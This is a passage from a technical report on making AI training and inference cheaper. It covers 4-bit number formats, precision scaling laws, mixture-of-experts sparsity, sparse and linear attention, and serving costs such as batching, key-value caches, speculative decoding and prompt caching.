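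Halving the bits per number halves storage and data movement and shrinks the circuits. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length, so with shorter mantissas more multipliers fit on the same chip, and each operation uses less energy. The bit counts and speeds below come from Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training*, published in November 2026.

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Bits per value, with scale factors | Rated speed on a GB300 |
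|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 32 | |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 16 | 1× |
| MXFP8 | 1, 4, 3 | 8.25 | 2× |
| NVFP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 4.5 | 6× |

Neural networks originally used 32-bit numbers throughout. BF16, a 16-bit format, later became the default for language models, and Nvidia's H100 generation brought 8-bit training, as *MOSS* (2025) recounts. DeepSeek-V3 showed in 2024 that 8 bits were enough to pretrain a frontier-scale model. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added 4-bit arithmetic. Even in 4-bit training, the optimiser keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because most updates are so small that a coarse format would round them away.

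### How 4-bit training works

A layer's parameters vary too much in size for eight magnitudes to cover them all. Developers therefore divide them into small blocks and give each block its own scale factor. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.12. Dividing every number in the block by 0.02 turns the largest into 6, the highest value the format can hold. Another number, 0.052, becomes 2.6 and rounds to 3, which represents 0.06. A third, 0.004, becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

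MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and scale factors that are powers of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and finer scale factors. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each format. The MXFP4 model's final loss was about 2.5% above that of a BF16 model, compared with 1.5% for the NVFP4 model. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

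An unusually large number, or outlier, makes the rest of its block less accurate, because the scale factor has to fit the outlier and many of the smaller numbers then round to zero. Before rounding, Nvidia applies a Hadamard transform, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours, for example turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Transforming both matrices in a multiplication leaves the product unchanged, so no later step has to reverse the transform.

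Rounding causes a separate problem for gradients, the backward pass's estimates of how each parameter should change. Ordinary rounding always turns 3.2 into 3, and small errors in the same direction can build up over a long training run. Stochastic rounding turns 3.2 into 3 with 80% probability and into 4 with 20% probability, so the result is correct on average. Nvidia uses it only for gradients, because in the forward pass the added noise does more harm than good.

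Some layers still need more than 4 bits. Nvidia's largest experiment kept attention, several smaller parts and 16% of the linear layers (those that multiply by a matrix of parameters) in BF16. Most of those linear layers were near the end of the network. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best techniques from several methods, but its 8-billion-parameter model still became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used 4 bits.

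### What it costs and what it gains

| Model | Training tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters (Nvidia, 2025) | 10 trillion | 8-bit run | About 1.5% |
| 8 billion (Agrusa and colleagues) | 1 trillion | BF16 run | Under 1.2% |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active (Agrusa and colleagues) | 1 trillion | BF16 run | Under 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Short BF16 continuations | Under 0.4% |

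The 12-billion-parameter model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's until the learning rate began to fall near the end of training. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro against 62.62% for the 8-bit model, though its average coding score was about three points lower.

Nvidia tested the effect of 4-bit training on the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra by taking copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switching them to BF16 and training them for another 74 billion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). The first two copies ended with losses about a third of a percent lower than the 4-bit model's. The third became unstable at the same point as the 4-bit model, so 4-bit arithmetic probably didn't cause the instability. Nvidia didn't train a full BF16 version, which might have done better than these copies. The true gap would then be larger.

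Even a loss gap of a third of a percent takes noticeably more compute to close. In the comparison of MXFP4 with NVFP4, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.34% takes about 11% more training. The corrected loss formula implies that a model near its loss floor would need about 1.4 times the compute to close the same gap. Part of this extra compute is avoidable, because Nvidia found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training narrows the gap.

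Measured training speed-ups are well below the chips' ratings. Nvidia's GB200 is rated as 4 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, but Nvidia measured a speed-up of only 1.59× for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, according to Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA NVFP4 Training Delivers 1.59x Speed Boost Without Accuracy Loss*. *Quartet II* (2026) reports speed-ups of 1.48× to 1.68× on the closely related B200, for models of 3.3 to 11 billion parameters. Combining the *Quartet II* speed-ups with a loss penalty of 1.1× to 1.4× leaves a net gain over BF16 of between almost nothing and 1.5×. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports a worse trade-off. A run of 100 billion tokens with 4-bit linear layers and partly 8-bit attention was only 1.11 times as fast as BF16, and its loss was 2.2% higher.

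Many developers already train in 8 bits, so the gain over 8 bits matters more to them. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured a gain of 8% in pretraining and 20% in reinforcement learning. It used 4 bits only in the forward pass, which is a third of the arithmetic. Even if that third ran three times as fast and everything besides arithmetic took no time, training would speed up by only 29%. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports a larger gain, with a 4-bit benchmark run 1.9 times as fast as the previous 8-bit entry. But benchmark entries can also differ in chips and software, so the format may not account for the whole gain.

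### Which models use 4 bits

At least three large models of 2026 used 4-bit arithmetic in pretraining. Nvidia trained two of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the smaller model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Ultra's training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so 4-bit training works at a scale not far below the frontier. The third model, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Its expert layers use 4 bits in the forward pass from pretraining through reinforcement learning, but 8 bits in the backward pass. The leading closed developers rarely disclose their number formats.

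Other developers switch to 4 bits only after pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes quantisation-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights during post-training while the optimiser updates a higher-precision master copy. This lets the model adapt to the rounding before release. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking also store their experts in 4 bits but leave attention, the router and the embeddings in higher precision. Switching after pretraining reduces the cost of running a model but not the cost of pretraining it.

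### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in low precision has the same effect as removing parameters. Their law keeps the usual loss formula but replaces N, the number of parameters, with

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. The function levels off as P rises, so going from 16 bits to 8 costs little and each further cut costs more. Rounding a finished model adds a separate penalty:

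extra loss = C × D^a / N^b × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, and C, a, b and c are positive constants. The penalty grows with training data and shrinks with model size, so it is largest for small models trained on huge amounts of text. Eventually, more pretraining makes the rounded model worse.

Later results suggest that warning is less serious for developers who train the model further after rounding it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of Super kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 model's accuracy across 36 benchmarks, even though the earlier model that Super was built from had been trained on a corpus of 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia trained the rounded model to imitate the original, whereas the 2024 penalty applies to rounding without further training. The earlier model had also been pretrained in 4 bits, which may have helped.

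The 2024 law has a more basic weakness. It implies that a larger model can always make up for lower precision. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, add two error terms that don't shrink with more parameters or data, one for each pass:

L = E + [A/(effective parameters)^α + B/(effective tokens)^β]^γ + ε_forward + ε_backward

Here γ is an ordinary fitted exponent. They use a toy example to show how such an error can persist. Suppose the ideal value of a weight is 0.25 but the format allows only whole numbers. The best choice is 0, with a loss of 1/16. But training raises the precise master copy of the weight when the rounded weight is 0 and lowers it when the rounded weight is 1. The rounded weight therefore keeps cycling through 1, 0, 0, 0, and the average loss stays at 3/16 however long training lasts.

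Real models show this oscillation too. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found weights whose rounded values kept jumping while the master copy barely moved. They set those weights to the nearest value the format allows. On a 20-billion-parameter model, this cut the extra steps that 4-bit training required from 20% to 5%. But the runs covered only about 2 billion tokens, and Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion.

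If the persistent errors are real, larger runs should use more bits, because the rest of the loss shrinks while those errors remain. Kim and colleagues calculate the best choice for a chip that runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit arithmetic 1.8 times as fast. They find that the forward pass should switch from 4 bits to 8 at about 10²⁰ FLOP, and the backward pass at about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Nemotron 3 Ultra used over 100 times the compute of the backward-pass threshold, so by this calculation Nvidia should have trained it in 8 bits. But the largest run used to fit the law took only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the backward-pass threshold is an extrapolation by a factor of roughly 250.

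Theory doesn't settle how far precision can be cut. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, low precision adds an error and reduces the effective amount of data. It also suggests that floating-point formats, unlike integer formats, preserve the effective number of parameters. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) concludes that, with stochastic rounding, low precision need not create an error floor if the model and its training time both grow. Nemotron 3 Ultra's loss gap was almost the same after 5 and 10 trillion tokens, which fits a persistent error, but fewer effective parameters could produce the same pattern.

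Developers also disagree about which part of training to move to 4 bits first. Kim and colleagues recommend the backward pass, since it contains two thirds of the arithmetic and its persistent error is about half that of the forward pass. Thinking Machines Lab started with the forward pass instead, so its model could run in 4 bits as soon as training ended. The better choice may depend on how much the developer expects to use the model.

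### Below 4 bits

Ternary models restrict each weight to −1, 0 or +1. If the three values are equally common, each weight takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits to store. Multiplying by such a weight only requires adding a number, subtracting it or skipping it. BitNet, the best-known family of ternary models, still uses 8 bits for the numbers passed between layers, as *LLMPi* (2025) explains.

*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter ternary model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, that performs about as well as leading full-precision models of similar size. Its weights would fit in about 0.4 gigabytes. The comparison used models that other developers had trained on different data, so it can't isolate the effect of ternary weights. Training also used a BF16 master copy of the weights. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites successors including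 Maple, a mixture of experts with 20 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. Maple is still far smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the persistent error that Kim and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt that results at this size will carry over to larger models.

One-bit weights, which allow only −1 and +1, seem to work better for compressing an existing model than for training one from scratch. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a 130-million-parameter model converted to 1 bit with 20 billion tokens of training was 2.4% more accurate than one trained in 1 bit from scratch on 1.26 trillion tokens. However, conversion still requires all the compute needed to train the original model.

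Ternary weights, at about 1.58 bits each, could cut storage by at most about 2.5× compared with 4-bit weights, and 1-bit weights could cut it by at most 4×. Counting NVFP4's scale factors raises these limits to about 2.8× and 4.5×, but low-bit models need some scale factors too. When reading the weights takes nearly all the time, as in generating text for one user, the speed-up could approach the same limits. Training would gain less because it still needs precise gradients and master weights.

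A model that has memorised a lot may not be able to shrink that far. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on artificial facts stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with their parameters rounded to 8 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, based on models trained on random data, which can only be memorised.

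A 1-bit weight can't hold 2 bits of knowledge, so a model that is full, meaning it already stores as many facts as it can, would need more weights to keep them all at that precision. If the original model held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, storage could fall from 4 bits per original parameter to 2 at best, a saving of 2×. If it held 3.6 bits, the saving would be only 1.1×. These limits apply only to full models, and some skills may take up much less space than facts. That could explain how BitNet does well on benchmarks with 1.58 bits per weight.

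Going from 32 bits to 1 takes five halvings, and the most advanced training runs have already made three of them, reaching 4 bits in most of their arithmetic. For a developer who trains in 8 bits on existing chips, the measurements suggest a remaining gain of less than 2×, and possibly only about 10%. A GB300's rated speed triples from 8 bits to 4, but using more of that advantage would require faster memory, networks and supporting operations, so it would count as better utilisation. Below 4 bits, the remaining gain is mainly in storing and running models, and it is probably closer to 2× than to 4× if none of their stored knowledge can be lost.

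## How much computation can be skipped?

Sparsity saves computation by skipping operations, whereas lower precision reduces the resources each operation needs. A model can skip some of its parameters, some of the earlier text, or individual multiplications by zero. Many large models already skip more than 95% of their parameters, which limits the further savings from skipping parameters.

### How a mixture of experts works

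Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small matrix called the router gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The next layer has its own router and experts. Many designs also include a shared expert that processes every token. The router and experts learn together during training, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

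A model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters include only the experts chosen for a token and the parts that every token uses. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a trillion-parameter model with 32 billion active per token. Franzen (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters for Large 4, a model of about the same size from the French company Mistral. The table adds figures from Mistral (2025), Nvidia, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and the model card for *Kimi K3*.

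| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 1.4% and 3% |
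| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 5% |

The active share has hardly fallen since Kimi K2, except when DeepSeek's newest model is processing a prompt. Most prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 of that model's 40 layers. This nearly halves the arithmetic for processing a prompt but shouldn't help pretraining, where the model has to predict every token.

### The gain over dense models

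In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group measured the compute saved by sparsity. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture of experts needs. They trained over 300 models, with budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in the main experiments. They added experts while keeping the arithmetic per token fixed, which lowered the share of active experts from 100% to 0.8%, and loss fell across the whole range.

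Expert size mattered too. Splitting the experts into smaller ones helped up to a point, then made loss worse. The best experts had an inner layer about a sixth as wide as the model itself, compared with four times as wide in an ordinary feed-forward network. With experts of that size, the fitted law simplifies to

efficiency leverage ≈ (A + 0.016)^(−p)

A is the share of experts that are active. The exponent p is 0.65 at 10²² FLOP and rises by 0.076 with each tenfold increase in compute, so this is one of the scale-dependent improvements.

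To test the law, the researchers trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion. For each token, a layer ran 12 of 384 experts plus a shared one. A dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens and needed about seven times the compute. The sparse model averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks and the dense one 44.0, although the sparse model did much worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). Their final losses differed by about 0.01. That difference is worth roughly 16% of the dense model's parameters under the corrected loss formula from earlier, so the true gain could be from 6× to 8×.

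An earlier study estimated the gain at more than 10×. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that study's sparser model design and partly to its use of the same training settings at every scale.

### Where the returns flatten

Each row of this table has four times as many experts to choose from as the row above, except the last, which shows the limit for infinitely many experts. The values come from the fitted law.

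| Share of experts active | Gain over dense at 10²² FLOP | Gain over dense at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 3.6× | 5.6× |
| 3.1% | 7.2× | 14× |
| 0.8% | 11× | 26× |
| Approaching 0% | 14× | 37× |

At 10²² FLOP, the first quadrupling doubles the gain, the second adds about 55%, and all further increases together add less than 30%. The right-hand column is much less reliable because it extrapolates to more than 30,000 times the largest budget in the main experiments. The limit depends on the constant 0.016, which the researchers estimated from a few very sparse models.

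Other studies agree that sparsity helps but differ on where it stops helping. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that greater sparsity, with more total parameters and fewer active ones, lowers the achievable loss at every budget it covers. A 2022 study cited by Tian and colleagues found that the gains shrink substantially beyond 256 experts. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) finds that loss rises sharply as a model becomes nearly dense but barely changes around the best ratio of total to active parameters, so a developer already near that ratio would gain little by adjusting it.

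Theory doesn't rule out much larger pools of experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an error bound in which the number of experts to choose from appears only inside a logarithm, so learning to choose among more of them takes little extra data.

According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), Moonshot gave K2 384 experts, up from DeepSeek-V3's 256, because its own experiments showed lower loss at the same compute. K2 uses 8 of its 384 experts, and K3 uses 16 of 896. Moonshot estimates that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's, but that includes new attention, better data and other changes. By Tian and colleagues' law, the change in experts would account for only 5 to 7%.

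### A dense and a sparse model at equal compute

The dense model in the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. A sparse model with 100 billion active parameters and 3 trillion in total uses the same 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same text. If sparsity gives the 7× gain seen in tests, the sparse model's reducible loss is about 0.07 instead of 0.10, and its total loss 1.89 instead of 1.92. A dense model would need 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it.

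The FLOP count leaves out several resources, most obviously memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the sparse model takes up 6 terabytes and the dense one 0.2, so the sparse model needs 75 H100s just to hold its parameters, while the dense one needs 3. Storing the experts at 4 bits per parameter reduces the memory needed, but Kimi still recommends running K3 on at least 64 connected chips.

Each expert also trains on less text. If a layer uses 1 expert in 32, the average expert trains on about 470 billion of the 15 trillion tokens. Tian and colleagues found that sparse models do best with larger batches and more training text for the same compute. By their fits, the best sparse model at 10²² FLOP trains on about 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense one, which is a disadvantage if good text is scarce. Generating text efficiently also takes larger batches. An H100 needs about 300 tokens per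 batch to keep its arithmetic units busy, so if each expert gets 1 token in 32, the batch has to contain about 9,600.

Communication grows with the number of active experts because each one needs a copy of the token's vector. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that K3 reduces this communication by compressing the vector before sending it to the experts, as Nvidia's largest Nemotron model also does.

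Finally, a router can send too many tokens to a few experts. If one chip receives 1.5 times its share, the others have to wait and that step takes about 1.5 times as long. DeepSeek corrects this by adjusting a small bias on each expert's score after every training step. It uses separate biases for text and images because the router tends to send them to different experts. Poor balance also makes the model worse, and Tian and colleagues found that it shifts the best design towards fewer, larger experts.

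Some of these overheads lower utilisation. If the dense run reaches 40% utilisation and the sparse run 30%, a 7× reduction in FLOP becomes a reduction of about 5× in chip time. This is still a large gain, which is why so many developers accept the extra memory use.

### Why attention gets expensive

In full attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then uses the results as weights to average their values. A text of T tokens requires about T²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples the number of comparisons. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons in each of a layer's many attention heads.

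The savings from skipping comparisons therefore depend on the length of the text. In the typical design described earlier, with a width of about 8,000, attention adds 6% to the other arithmetic at 4,000 tokens, 100% at 64,000 and about 1,600% at a million. Even if attention required no computation, pretraining on short texts would be only slightly faster.

There is probably no shortcut that computes attention exactly. Josh Alman and Zhao Song's *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) covers the case where the number of dimensions per head grows like log T. If the entries in the queries and keys stay well below √(log T), an algorithm can compute attention to high accuracy in time almost proportional to T. If the entries can reach about that size, no algorithm can do it in time T^(2−ε) for any fixed ε above zero. This assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that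 certain logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination. Large entries let a token put nearly all its weight on its best match, which turns attention into a search over all pairs.

This limit applies to the worst possible inputs, and ordinary text may be easier. It also doesn't prevent constant-factor savings or designs that replace full attention with something else.

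### Sparse attention

DeepSeek's sparse attention adds an indexer, a component that takes little compute and gives every earlier token a rough score. The main attention step then processes only the highest-scoring tokens. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses this method, selects up to 2,048 positions per query. At a million tokens, the main step skips 99.8% of the text. The indexer still scans all of it, so the total work remains quadratic, but with a much smaller constant.

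DeepSeek-V4 reduces the scan by merging neighbouring tokens. Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes two kinds of layer. One merges tokens four to one and selects 1,024 of the merged entries, while the other merges them 128 to one and attends to all the merged entries. Both also attend to the latest 128 tokens unmerged. V4.1-Flash reduces the scan further. According to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*, only the first indexer in the second half of the network scans the whole text, and later ones search a fixed-size pool of candidates selected by the first.

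These methods save a lot. DeepSeek (2026) says that its first model with sparse attention, V3.2-Exp, came with price cuts of more than 50%. Nvidia reports that V4 uses 73% fewer FLOP per generated token than V3.2, which already had sparse attention. For V4.1-Flash, going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context raises the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter, counting 8-bit and 4-bit operations as a half and a quarter of a 16-bit one. Removing that increase entirely would save just 20% at a million tokens, so this model has little left to gain from cheaper long-context attention. (These designs also shrink the stored context, which matters for the cost of running a model.)

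### Linear attention and what it forgets

Linear attention skips the comparisons between each new token and all the earlier ones. It keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, adds each new token's key and value to it, and reads from it with the next query, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. But a table built from keys with 128 dimensions can keep at most 128 keys fully separate. Beyond that, stored items start to interfere with one another unless the model overwrites old ones.

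This limits a model's ability to recall earlier text. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared attention to gated convolutions, a related design that also avoids comparing all pairs. Recall failures explained 82% of the difference in prediction quality. On a recall test, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

Developers therefore mix linear and full attention. K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 with full attention, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that 2026 hybrids most commonly use full attention in about a quarter of their layers. The full layers do most of the attention arithmetic on very long texts, so a mix like K3's can cut that arithmetic by at most 3.9×. K3.1 Pro removed that limit by switching the 24 layers to sparse attention. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* reports that a hybrid beat full attention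 on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, so the loss of recall may be small in a good mixture. Sparse attention can also lose information, because it skips any position the indexer scores too low. If a question depends on tens of thousands of scattered details, they won't all fit into 2,048 positions at once.

### Zeros that chips can't skip

Pruning sets the least useful weights of a trained model to zero. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) removed up to 60% of the weights in models with about 175 billion parameters, with almost no increase in loss. Activation sparsity occurs when the numbers passed between layers are zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that only 3% of the values inside the feed-forward networks of one Transformer were non-zero. Newer models often use smooth activation functions that rarely produce exact zeros, so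 developers have to round small values to zero or change the function.

Skipping these zeros is harder than finding them. AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so they save time only if an entire block is zero. If 90% of the weights are zero in random places, 18.5% of 4 × 4 blocks are entirely zero, and virtually no 16 × 16 blocks are. The chip also has to store where the remaining weights are. If half of the weights are removed and one extra bit per position marks which ones remain, average storage per position falls from 16 bits to 9 for 16-bit weights, but only from 4 bits to 3 for 4-bit weights. Pruning is therefore worth less to developers who already use low precision.

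Nvidia's chips can skip zeros if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and their doubled "with sparsity" ratings assume this pattern. Pruning to fit the pattern usually reduces accuracy more than pruning without that constraint, and a developer who prunes after training has already paid for the full training run.

The problem with activation sparsity is instead that each token needs different parts of the network. If each token uses a random 5% of the neurons, a batch of 64 tokens needs 96% of them, so the chip has to fetch nearly all the weights anyway. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) generated text about twice as fast as well-tuned standard software by predicting which parts a token would need, but such gains shrink as batches grow. A mixture of experts works better with batches because it skips whole matrices and can group the tokens that need the same expert.

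### What is left to skip

A developer who still trains dense models could probably cut chip time by about 5× by switching to a mixture of experts. For a developer who already activates only about 2% of experts, as K3 does, Tian and colleagues' law limits the further gain to 1.7× at 10²² FLOP and 2× at 10²⁵, even with infinitely many experts. Quadrupling the number of experts would give 1.4× to 1.6×, before accounting for four times the expert memory and any extra communication.

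More efficient attention could give up to a 2× gain for a developer who trains on texts of 64,000 tokens with full attention, but very little for one who already uses a design like DeepSeek's. Pruning and activation sparsity might make training 10 to 30% more efficient on current chips, though that range is a guess. Altogether, a remaining pretraining gain of about 1.5× to 2× seems a reasonable estimate for the developers with the sparsest models, with 3× as an optimistic limit. The leading closed companies don't publish their sparsity ratios, so some may have more left to gain.

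## How much cheaper can running a model become?

Running a model gets cheaper when a provider gets more tokens out of each chip, when a smaller model can do the same work, or when a model solves a problem in fewer tokens. Serving the same model more efficiently on the same chips could perhaps cut costs by a factor of three. The savings from smaller models and fewer tokens have no such clear limit. The price of a fixed level of performance has recently fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and these two changes probably explain much of that fall.

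### Generating one token at a time

A model can process a whole prompt at once but has to generate its answer one token at a time. The chip reads all the active parameters from memory again for each new token, so generation for one user is memory-bound.

Storing the weights in 4 bits reduces the time needed to read them from memory, but serving a single user still leaves more than 99% of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. At that precision, 100 billion active parameters take up 50 gigabytes, which a recent chip reads in about 6 milliseconds at 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. The arithmetic for one token is 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which takes 0.02 milliseconds at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

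Batching spreads the cost of each read over many users. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the batch size at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

critical batch = bytes per parameter × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

In this example, adding users makes tokens cheaper until there are about 310. If the chip rents for $4 an hour (an assumed price), a million tokens cost about $7 with one user and 2 cents with 310. Beyond that point, more users slow everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

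Real costs stay well above 2 cents, partly because users want fast answers. A provider can speed up generation by splitting the model across more chips, so that each one reads less data. But the chips must then exchange results up to four times per layer, and each exchange takes roughly 10 microseconds, however little data it carries. In a model with 100 layers, these exchanges can take up to 4 milliseconds per token, and adding more chips can't remove this delay. Larger batches also require the chips to exchange more data, so fast services keep their batches small.

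Erdil's model estimates this trade-off for H100s at $2 an hour. Llama 3.1 405B, with 8-bit weights, costs $1.31 per million tokens at 61 tokens per second. It reaches its top speed of 122 tokens per second when 48 chips serve a single user, which works out to about $220 per million tokens. The shortest possible time per token is inversely proportional to the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth cuts that time by only about 20%.

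### The stored context

Attention uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Recomputing them for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so the chip stores them in a key-value cache and reads them from there each time. Each user has a separate cache, so users in a batch can't share one read of it as they do with the weights.

Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, caches about 360 kilobytes for each token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips have to read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token they generate. Erdil calculates that these reads alone cost about $6 per million output tokens on H100s. When the chips serve more than seven such users at once, reading the caches takes longer than reading the model's parameters.

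Mistral Large 2 already shares each set of keys and values among 12 query heads, which makes its cache 12 times smaller. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version, at about 60 kilobytes per token, and is roughly six times cheaper to run on long texts, but its attention then takes four times as much arithmetic. Erdil finds that such models often become limited by arithmetic at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, beyond which a smaller cache no longer speeds them up. Further savings require attending to fewer tokens, as the sparse designs in the last section do.

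### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding is another way to use the idle arithmetic capacity. A small draft model generates the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. If the draft model gave a token a probability of 50% and the large model gives it 30%, the system keeps it with probability 30/50, or 60%. After a rejection, the system discards the remaining draft tokens and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did. The output has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had generated it alone.

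*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives the average number of tokens per pass of the large model:

tokens per pass = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

Here γ is the number of guesses and α, the acceptance rate, is the chance that the large model accepts a guess. The formula assumes this chance is the same for every token.

| Acceptance rate | 2 guesses | 4 guesses | 8 guesses | Unlimited guesses |
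|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 10 |

Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured a rate of 0.54 when a 1-billion-parameter model drafted tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model, with little difference between chat (0.57) and mathematics (0.52). At a rate of 0.54, even unlimited guesses would give only 2.2 tokens per pass, before counting the time spent on drafting.

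The best reported speed-ups are larger. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports text generation almost 5 times as fast as ordinary decoding for a 70-billion-parameter model, and 30% faster than the best earlier methods. But the gains were largest with small batches. In *AgentSpec* (2026), one popular method was over 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding for a single request, but slower once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. *JS$^2$* (2026) found that under heavy load even a single guess per pass could slow the system down.

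Batching and speculation use the same idle arithmetic capacity, so a 5× gain from speculation can't be multiplied by the full gain from batching. With 32 users, each with four guesses and one confirmed token, the large model processes 160 tokens per pass, which can use up much of that spare capacity. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on vLLM, a widely used serving program, and found that checking the guesses took most of the time and that real speed-ups fell well short of the theoretical limit. Speculation is more useful with long contexts, where checking several tokens requires only one read of the cache.

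### Separating prompts from answers

If prompt processing and generation run on the same chips, a long prompt can delay everyone else's answers. Many providers therefore run the two on separate groups of chips, each with its own batch sizes. This reduces waiting but not the total amount of work, and the cache has to move from one group to the other. At 50 gigabytes per second, moving the 36 gigabytes from the Mistral example would take 0.7 seconds, and moving DeepSeek-V3's 6 gigabytes would take about 0.1 seconds.

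Keeping the cache between requests reduces computation. An AI agent may call a model dozens of times, sending the whole history each time. If each of 50 calls adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2.55 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones. Caching would cut the input bill for this task from $12.75 to about $1.73.

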